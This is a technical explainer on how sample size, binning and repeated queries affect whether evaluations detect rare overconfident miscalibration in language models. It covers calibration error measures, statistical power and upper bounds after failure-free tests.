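# Sample size and repetition in detecting rare miscalibration in language model evaluations

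## What calibration is, and how it can fail rarely

A language model can give a confidence with each answer, which is the probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, if it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. A model is miscalibrated if it is overconfident, with only half of those answers correct, or underconfident, with 95% of them correct.

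Confidence matters because it decides what happens to an answer. Software can send a doubtful question to a stronger model, withhold the answer, or pass it to a person; these are among the uses that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues list in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). None of these safeguards catches a wrong answer that arrives with 95% attached. The hardest case for an evaluation is the rare overconfident failure: a wrong answer given with high confidence, in a small share of questions or runs, more often than that confidence allows. Whether an evaluation finds it depends largely on how many different questions the evaluator asks and how often the evaluator repeats each one. (A repeat is a further independent query with the same question and settings.)

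### A reliability table

The standard way to check calibration is to group forecasts by their stated probability and compare that probability with how often the event happened. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. No single forecast could have shown this, because even well-calibrated forecasts of an 80% chance of rain are followed by a dry day one time in five.

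The same table works for a language model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick open geometry conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. The model then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed unusable items, 87 conjectures remained.

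| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

A calibrated model would have gaps near zero. Here the model stated 61.7% on average and solved 10.3%. The numbers still carried some information, since the model solved a larger share of the conjectures it rated between 80% and 89% than of those it rated lower. This is an unusual test in that the model gave its confidence before the attempt, as a forecast, while most evaluations ask for confidence in an answer that already exists. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the name response calibration for the more common kind. Its condition is that among answers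 with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p, for every value of p:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p

"Correct" refers here to the one answer the model happened to give. (Capability calibration, their alternative, compares confidence with the model's success rate over repeats of the same question.)

### Where the number comes from

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three main ways evaluators obtain a model's confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, researchers asked each of 15 models the same 200 questions three times, requesting a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. Asking works with any model, but the reply may partly reflect the wording of the request.

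Confidence can also be measured from the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability it gave to the tokens of its answer can serve as its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant that lets the model begin to write a confidence value, then averages over the ten digits it could write next, weighting each by its probability. Companies often restrict access to token probabilities, which is one reason stated numbers are so common in evaluations of commercial models.

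An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers agree, the confidence is 80%. The reasoning is that a model that knows the answer should keep giving it, though a model can also keep repeating the same mistake. This method also takes several queries to produce the confidence, before anyone checks it.

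### Two scores

Evaluators usually reduce a reliability table to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence (bins), take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

For the conjectures, ECE is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87, or 51.3 points. The 90-point gap in the last row adds only about one point because that row contains a single conjecture. ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and it has other statistical faults.

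The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. Twenty answers at 95% with one of them wrong therefore score (19 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) ÷ 20 = 0.0475. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

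The Brier score depends on how much the model knows as well as on its calibration, so the twenty answers score 0.0475 rather than zero even though they are perfectly calibrated. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and states 25% confidence is also calibrated, but scores 0.1875. The score for the conjectures was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every item would have given. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Brier's original definition, which Silva Filho and colleagues keep, gives twice the value for a question with two outcomes.

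### Why the same question gets different answers

Calibration is harder to assess because a model usually doesn't give each question one fixed answer. The software that runs the model normally picks each next token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output is fixed.

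In practice, output varies even at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so traffic can change the last digits of a token's score. This usually doesn't change the text. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two best tokens are nearly tied, the small difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that write out long reasoning before they answer are especially susceptible to this, and also traces changed answers to the number and version of the graphics chips.

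*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, has the clearest demonstration that a model can depart from its usual output in fewer than one in a hundred runs, even under settings that most people would expect to prevent this. The lab sent an open Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless.

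When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. A separate test job took 42 seconds with the better version, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open program for running models. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, repeats the random draws but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, does not remove the variation in arithmetic. That variation also affects confidence, because the token probabilities shift between identical runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies these shifts.

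A deterministic test may not suit an evaluator looking for rare failures. If the public service isn't deterministic, users will encounter the branch that occurs 8 times in 1,000, but a test with fixed arithmetic may never produce it.

When a model is given the same problem repeatedly, its final answer can change as well as its wording. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty economics problems in four versions each, and repeated this five times at a temperature setting of zero. The final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over the five rounds. Some of this variation may be ordinary random sampling, because not every model accepts the setting. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues note in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) that OpenAI's models do not accept a temperature when their reasoning mode is at medium or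 high.

### Occasional and persistent failures

When a model's answers to the same question vary, each question has its own failure probability p, the chance that a single query gives a wrong or unacceptable answer. The same overall failure rate can come from occasional failures, which appear in only a small share of a question's repeats, or from persistent failures, which affect few questions but appear in nearly every repeat of them.

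Tufino and colleagues found both persistent and occasional failures when they gave three models a 21-item physics test 30 times. One item has a drawing of a boat moving along a river while a drone flies to the opposite bank, and the model must work out how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, failed persistently on this item, choosing the same wrong option in all 30 runs. Each time, it misread the drawing and then applied correct physics to the wrong picture. Turning the reasoning mode on barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash failed occasionally on a different item, giving a wrong answer in one of 30 runs.

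An evaluator who asks each question once would catch the boat failure every time, provided the boat question is in the test, but would miss the Gemini failure in about 29 attempts out of 30, even with the right question in the test. Estimating confidence from agreement between repeated answers would miss the boat failure instead, because it would give 100% confidence to an answer that is always wrong.

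A model can fail an item persistently because of how the item is worded. GPT-5.2 failed another item in 97% of runs when the translation from Italian used the word "comoving", which has a specialised meaning in relativity. After the researchers replaced it with "attached", the model answered correctly 80% of the time.

A single wrong answer also doesn't show which kind of failure produced it. Yang and colleagues took questions that the model had answered incorrectly in one sample and estimated its success rate on each. The rates ranged from 0 to 1.

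### One wrong answer at 95%

A single wrong answer given at 95% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets one in twenty such answers wrong on average. Over twenty such answers, its chance of making at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A model that never erred at 95% confidence would also be miscalibrated, because it would be underconfident. The last row of the conjecture table also proves little by itself, since it contains one forecast of 90% and one failure, which a calibrated forecaster would produce one time in ten. The table as a whole is much stronger evidence of miscalibration. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the stated chances had been right and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 10⁻²⁴. Some of the conjectures had related proofs, so the outcomes were probably not independent,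 but the probability is so small that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

This is also why the definition of a rare overconfident failure needs the words "more often than that confidence allows". A model that errs on a question in one run out of 30 and states 95% has not overstated anything. If it states 99.9%, it errs about 33 times as often as it should. (The error may be unacceptable either way, if the question is about a drug dose. That is a matter of reliability, and calibration does not settle it.)

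The errors that calibration permits can hide a serious fault. Take a hypothetical model that always states 95% confidence. On 99% of questions, that confidence is accurate, because the model has a 0.05 probability of failure at every query. On the remaining 1%, the affected questions, it is right only 5% of the time.

| Questions | Share | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
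| Ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Affected | 1% | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| All | 100% | 95% | 94.1% | 0.9 |

The overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. Every answer has the same confidence, so all of them fall into one bin, and the average gap is 0.9 points. Unlike the lone conjecture at 90%, the affected questions don't get their own row, because nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from the rest.

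Suppose an evaluator asks this model 1,000 different questions once each. On average, it gets 59 wrong, of which 49.5 are ordinary questions and 9.5 are affected ones. A wrong answer therefore has a 16% chance of coming from an affected question, up from 1% before the evaluator saw the answer. That is a reason to look at the question again, but the error is still more likely to be a chance mistake on an ordinary question.

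The constant 95% is a simplification, but some real models come close to it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Large models can do the same. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. Other models vary their confidence more, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *ConfidenceBench*. Any competent test would detect a 16-point gap like GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the made-up model's miscalibration is harder to detect because its average confidence nearly matches its accuracy.

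### Detecting, estimating, and setting a limit

An evaluation can "find the problem" in several senses, which need very different amounts of data. Detecting a failure means showing that it exists. For the made-up model, one affected question is enough, provided that the evaluator repeats it and gets the wrong answer far more often than 95% confidence allows. This result does not show how many other questions are affected.

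Estimating the rate means measuring how common the failure is, with a margin of error. In the conjecture study, 9 solutions out of 87 is a rate of 10.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 18.5%. The upper end is more than three times the lower end, even though the event happened nine times. An evaluator who has seen a failure only once or twice knows its rate much less precisely.

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release usually needs evidence that the failure rate is below a stated limit, such as one in a thousand. It is easy to read too much into a result with no failures. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 physics items correctly in all 30 runs. On any one of those items, a model with a true failure probability of 1% would still answer correctly 30 times in a row 74% of the time.

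## Why average calibration scores miss rare failures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it gives little weight to rare failures. If a share e of the questions has a calibration gap g, those questions can add at most e × g to ECE. In the hypothetical model, 1% of the questions have a gap of 0.9, so they add at most 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the model's ECE is 0.009, or 0.9 points. If the failure affected one question in a thousand, it could add at most 0.0009, even though the model would be just as wrong on those questions.

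The contribution can also be smaller than e × g, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Suppose the model states 95% confidence on every question but is slightly underconfident on the ordinary ones, getting 95.9% of them right. Its overall accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.959 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.950, so its ECE is zero and it meets the formal definition of calibration, even though it gets 95% of the affected questions wrong. Neither a larger sample nor narrower bins would change this score, because every answer has the same confidence.

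Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove that ECE is at least the difference between two products: the mean confidence on wrong answers times the share of wrong answers, and the mean doubt (one minus confidence) on right answers times the share of right answers. For the original made-up model, this is 0.95 × 0.059 − 0.05 × 0.941 = 0.009. The difference equals mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE therefore lies between this overall difference, in which overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel, and the average size of the gaps before any cancelling. For the version with underconfident ordinary questions, those limits are 0 and about 0.018, and ECE is at the lower one.

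### A calibrated model also scores above zero

A small ECE is hard to interpret because a perfectly calibrated model gets one too. Suppose a bin holds n answers with confidence s, and each has exactly that chance of being right. The observed accuracy still varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s) ÷ n). ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin that is too high by chance doesn't make up for another that is too low. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is about 0.80 standard deviations, which gives

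expected gap in a calibrated bin ≈ 0.80 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

With 300 questions and 15 bins, each bin holds about 20 answers. If the model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of √(s(1 − s)) is about 0.39, so the expected ECE is 0.80 × 0.39 ÷ √20, or 0.07. This is nearly eight times the 0.009 produced by the made-up model's fault. For B bins and N questions, the same calculation gives an expected ECE of about 0.31 × √(B ÷ N), so reducing it to 0.009 with 15 bins takes about 18,000 questions.

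The made-up model is an easier case, since all its answers fall in one bin. Even so, with 300 questions a calibrated model that always states 95% would have an expected ECE of 0.010, and the faulty model would have 0.013. The two are almost impossible to tell apart in a single evaluation. (Asking each question too few times adds noise of its own.)

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues studied this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, drew artificial samples from those curves, and compared the measured ECE with the true error, which they could calculate. In one simulation, they drew a million samples of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, and ECE with 15 bins was too high on average. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and smaller for models with larger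 true errors, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap, so random increases and decreases in its measured size mostly cancel out.

The bias can also lead to wrong decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods of correcting a classifier's confidence on ten classifiers. Choosing by the standard ECE gave the best method, as judged by their estimate of the true error, for three classifiers, while choosing by a less biased version gave the best method for seven.

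A miscalibrated model can even get a better score than a calibrated one. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which the model's probabilities are too close to 50%. The events are more predictable than the model claims, which reduces the random variation in each bin. With enough bins, this reduction outweighs the real gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, so the miscalibrated model has a lower average squared calibration error. The simulation used 10,000 answers, so the problem isn't limited to tiny samples.

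### Choosing the bins

An evaluator can reduce the noise by using fewer bins, but wider bins let more errors cancel. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both effects into one limit. For bins of equal width, the expected distance between measured ECE and the true error is at most

(1 + L) ÷ B + √(2B × ln 2 ÷ N)

where L limits how fast accuracy can change as confidence changes. The first term comes from the width of the bins and falls as B rises, while the second comes from the limited sample and grows with B. If L is 1 and there are 300 questions, the best choice is about 15 bins, which is also the conventional number. The limit is then 0.40. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error is usually far smaller, but it shows how little the theory promises at that size. The best number of bins grows with the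 cube root of N, and the limit shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many questions.

The placement of the bins also matters. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when each bin held the same number of answers than when each covered the same range of confidence. Their classifiers gave most answers very high confidence, so equal ranges left the lower bins nearly empty. They also propose using the data to set the number of bins, by adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

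Equal-count bins can dilute rare failures, though. Suppose a model gives the affected 1% of questions a higher confidence than the others. With 15 equal-count bins, the top bin contains a fifteenth of the answers, so it mixes the affected questions with nearly six times as many ordinary ones. A narrow bin at the top of the range would isolate them, but it would contain only about three answers in an evaluation of 300 questions.

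Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for how much the number of bins costs in power. The setting is slightly different, since the forecasts are for a continuous quantity and the test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles. If ε is the total deviation from an even spread, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best test is approximately

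N × ε² ÷ √(2B)

A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.5. Keeping that ratio takes four times as much data when the error to be detected is half as large, and twice as much when there are four times as many bins.

Kipnis illustrates the other side of the trade-off with an error that alternates between too high and too low in 50 complete waves across the range, with ε = 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin contains exactly one wave, so the error averages to zero. With 100 bins about 64% of the error remains, and with 303 bins about 96%. For 5,000 observations, 303 is the largest number of bins that keeps the combined probability of a false alarm and a miss at 10%. For an error of 0.009, the same formula gives a maximum of less than one bin. The comparison is rough because the formula measures error on a different scale from ECE, but it suggests that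 no choice of bins would make 5,000 observations enough to detect such a small error in the worst case.

### How large an error a test can detect

The most direct evidence on sample size comes from another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues. They spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1 and set the true accuracy equal to the confidence raised to a power. A power of 1 is perfect calibration, and higher powers make the model increasingly overconfident. They measured error as the root mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. They set a threshold that a calibrated model would exceed 5% of the time, and recorded how often a miscalibrated model failed to exceed it.

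Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A 10% error is serious in this simulation, corresponding to a power of about 1.45, at which answers with 50% confidence are right about 37% of the time. A 2% error corresponds to a power of about 1.08, at which those answers are right about 47% of the time.

The simulated fault affects nearly every level of confidence, so these figures don't apply directly to a failure on 1% of questions. They do show that an average score over a few hundred questions, the size of many evaluations, can reveal only large and widespread miscalibration.

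### Removing the bias

Statisticians can remove most of the bias by working with squared gaps. Define the error of an answer as its outcome (1 or 0) minus its confidence. If the errors of two different answers in a bin are multiplied together, the product equals the square of the true gap on average, because their random parts are independent. The bias comes from multiplying each answer's error by itself, which always gives a positive number. The debiased estimate leaves those terms out:

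debiased squared gap = ((sum of errors)² − sum of squared errors) ÷ (n(n − 1))

For twenty answers at 95% from a calibrated model, the likely results are:

| Wrong answers | Probability | Ordinary squared gap | Debiased squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 0 | −0.0025 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 0.0025 | −0.0022 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |

Over all possible results, the ordinary squared gap averages 0.0024 and the debiased one averages zero. The debiased estimate can be negative, even though a true squared gap cannot, and its negative values balance the positive ones. Debiasing does not reduce random variation, so a single estimate from a small sample is still unreliable.

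T-Cal, Lee and colleagues' method, uses this estimate to test calibration. It starts with two bins, repeatedly doubles the number, and calculates the debiased error each time, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the right number of bins. It rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated if any of these errors is too large. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at, say, 5%, it divides the 5% among all the tests, which makes each one stricter.

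T-Cal's basic version sets the number of bins from the sample size. In simulations where the error alternated rapidly between too high and too low, it detected smaller errors as the sample grew from 2,000 to 10,000. A test with a fixed number of bins did not improve, because the errors kept cancelling inside each bin.

Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can reliably detect every form of miscalibration. If the gap between confidence and accuracy can change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring confidence values, any finite sample can miss it. If the gap changes at a limited rate, the smallest detectable error for a question with two outcomes shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5), where N is the number of answers, so halving it takes almost six times as many answers. The theory also assumes that confidence varies continuously, whereas language models tend to state round numbers such as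 90 or 95. An evaluator can instead test each stated value separately with a standard test of a proportion. Neither approach helps when affected and ordinary questions have the same confidence, because both measure only how accuracy varies with confidence.

A model with a lower ECE sometimes fails the tests while one with a higher ECE passes. Lee and colleagues tested two image classifiers that had been through the same kind of correction. The one with an ECE of 0.62% failed, and the one with an ECE of 1.13% passed.

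### Intervals for the calibration error

A confidence interval is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it gives the range of errors compatible with the data. Evaluators often compute one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing answers many times, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works badly for models with small calibration errors. In simulations with 100 answers, bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often than the intended 90% of the time.

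The random variation in the debiased squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ N for a calibrated model, but only 1 ÷ √N for a miscalibrated one. Sun and colleagues derive an interval that allows for both cases and never includes negative values. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for the error ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which would show that the model is miscalibrated. Their interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, so they could not rule out that the model is calibrated.

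Four open language models answered the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 20 bins, the standard expected calibration error (ECE) was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated, but an evaluator who looked only at the standard scores would probably have concluded that all four were.

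Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval for a model's calibration error includes zero, the company can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. That is true, but it's weak evidence with only 100 questions, because almost any model's interval would include zero on a small enough test. For safety, the upper end of the interval matters more. The Alzheimer's model could have an error of 8%. Even a low upper end would limit only the average error, which can stay well below that limit when a model fails severely on 1% of questions.

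### How many questions the made-up model needs

For the made-up model, the evaluator can do without bins and simply test whether accuracy is below 95%. If accuracy is 95% under calibration and 94.1% with the fault, the number of questions for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power is

N = (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.941 × 0.059))² ÷ 0.009²

which comes to about 4,800, with each question asked once. On average, a calibrated model would make about 240 errors in such a test, and the faulty one about 285. The alarm goes off at roughly 270. With 1,000 questions the same test detects the fault only about 27% of the time, and with 300 about one time in eight.

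If the failure affects one question in a thousand, the difference in accuracy is 0.0009 and the test needs about 460,000 questions. That is almost a hundred times as many as for a failure ten times as common, because the formula squares the difference.

If 1% of questions are affected, 300 of these questions are enough to include at least one affected question about 95% of the time, by the rule of three (explained in the next section). An evaluation of that size will usually contain several of the errors it is meant to detect. The other 4,500 questions are needed to show that the total number of errors is higher than chance would produce.

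A positive result would also be ambiguous, because a model that is right 94.1% of the time on every question would produce the same result without having a severe failure. And if the model is slightly underconfident on ordinary questions, as in the version with an ECE of zero, the test cannot detect the severe failure at any sample size.

### Measures that look at the tail

Some measures give more weight to the worst errors or to the most confident answers. The maximum calibration error, which Wenger and colleagues define alongside ECE, is the largest gap at any level of confidence. In practice, evaluators take the largest gap in any bin. They can also count errors only among answers above a chosen confidence threshold, or use the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A wrong answer at 95% confidence has a logarithmic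 score of −ln 0.05 = 3.0, and one at 99.9% has a score of 6.9. The Brier scores for the same two errors are much closer, at 0.90 and 1.00.

How much these measures help depends on whether the model's confidence differs between the failures and its other answers. If every answer has 95% confidence, average accuracy, the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the error rate above a threshold all depend on the same total number of errors, so each needs 4,800 questions.

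A second made-up model states 99% confidence on a tenth of the questions and 95% on the rest. The affected 1% of questions are all in the 99% group, where they make up one question in ten. The model is calibrated on everything else. Its accuracy in the 99% group is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.896. The table shows roughly how many questions it takes to detect the fault in either model with each measure, again with 80% power at the 5% level.

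| Measure | Every answer at 95% | Failures among answers at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy against average confidence | 4,800 | 4,100 |
| Brier score | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Logarithmic score | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Largest gap in any of 15 bins (99% in a bin of its own) | 8,700 | 640 |
| Error rate at or above 99% (or 95%, for the first model) | 4,800 | 400 |

Detecting the second model's miscalibration takes about a tenth as many questions when we count errors among its answers at 99% confidence as when we measure average accuracy. In 400 questions, it gives about 40 such answers and gets about four wrong. A calibrated model would get 0.4 wrong on average, so three errors are enough to flag miscalibration.

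However, the error rate estimate uses only those 40 answers. If four are wrong, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. The evaluator also has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because trying several thresholds and reporting the worst result raises the chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated model above 5%.

The largest gap covers all the bins, so it requires no choice of threshold, but it depends on where the bins lie. The figure of 640 assumes that the answers at 99% have their own bin. With 15 bins of equal width, they would share the top bin with the answers at 95%, and the test would need about 7,300 questions. A false alarm can also come from any bin. The figures in the table allow for this by dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among 15 bins, so they are higher than those for a threshold chosen in advance. Without this correction, the maximum calibration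 error is very unstable. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidence, 300 questions and 15 bins, the largest gap is typically about 0.2, almost three times the expected ECE. In the conjecture study, the largest gap would be the 90-point one, which rests on a single forecast.

The logarithmic score needs neither bins nor a threshold, and it uses every answer, but a handful of answers can dominate it. One wrong answer at 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the total, about as much as 46 answers at 95% from a calibrated model add on average. A wrong answer at 100% makes the score infinite, and language models do state 100% in practice. Evaluators can avoid this by capping the confidence, but the result then depends partly on the cap. A wrong answer at full confidence scores 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 9.2 with a cap of 99.99%.

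## How many queries reveal a failure of a given rate

If a query fails with probability p, then n independent queries all succeed, and the evaluator misses the failure, with probability

chance of missing the failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of queries needed to keep that chance below a chosen level:

n = ln(miss chance) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 1% failure and a 5% miss chance, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 queries.

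| Failure probability | Chance that 10 queries find it | Queries for 50% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Ten queries have less than a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the "New York City" answer occurred in 8 of 1,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

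A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many queries to find. The increase was hundredfold in the previous section, where the evaluator had to show that a model made slightly more errors than its confidence allowed. The formula here assumes that the evaluator can recognise a single failure as one. That holds for a dangerous answer about a drug dose, but not for a single wrong answer at 95% confidence.

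The formula applies to repeats of one question, where p is that question's failure probability. It also applies to different questions drawn at random and asked once each, where p is the average over all questions. (Repeating several questions is more complicated, because questions differ in how often they fail.)

### What a clean result proves

When n queries produce no failures, the evaluator can use the same formula in reverse and ask how large p could plausibly be. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

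upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had had more than 30 cases without a particular complication. With only ten cases, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

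*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's rate. The old agent would also have caused no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the absence of reactions is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

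*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates written requirements into an engineering language and revises its output until a checker finds no errors. All 604 test cases eventually passed, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%. The bound applies only to similar cases run with the same mix of four models.

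### Five ways to calculate the bound

Evaluators often calculate margins of error with the normal approximation, which takes the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

If there are no failures, the observed failure rate and its standard error are both zero. The interval then runs from zero to zero, as though the evaluator had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the approximation for large samples, are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

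The results are much worse than that average when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 questions has no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling a set of correct answers produces only correct answers.

The Wilson interval keeps a nonzero width when there are no failures because it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every rate that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. With no failures in n repeats, its upper end is 1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²). The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly, without approximation. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) calculate in *Verification-Time Dependency on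 a Disappearing Evaluator* that an evaluator needs 157 clean repeats to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval below 2.4%. After 30 clean repeats, the upper end is still 11.35%.

The table compares the methods for 157 queries without a failure. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided interval splits that risk equally between the two sides, so its upper end is higher.

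| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Rule of three | 1.91% | – |
| Exact binomial | 1.89% | 2.32% |
| Wilson | 1.69% | 2.39% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.88% | 2.31% |

Apart from the normal approximation, the methods roughly agree, and choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided interval matters more than choosing a method. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. But they judge the methods by average performance over a wide range of accuracies, and someone setting a safety limit may prefer the exact bound because its guarantee holds at every failure rate. The one-sided Wilson bound is slightly too low here, since a model with a true failure rate of 1.69% would pass all 157 queries 6.8% of the time instead of 5%.

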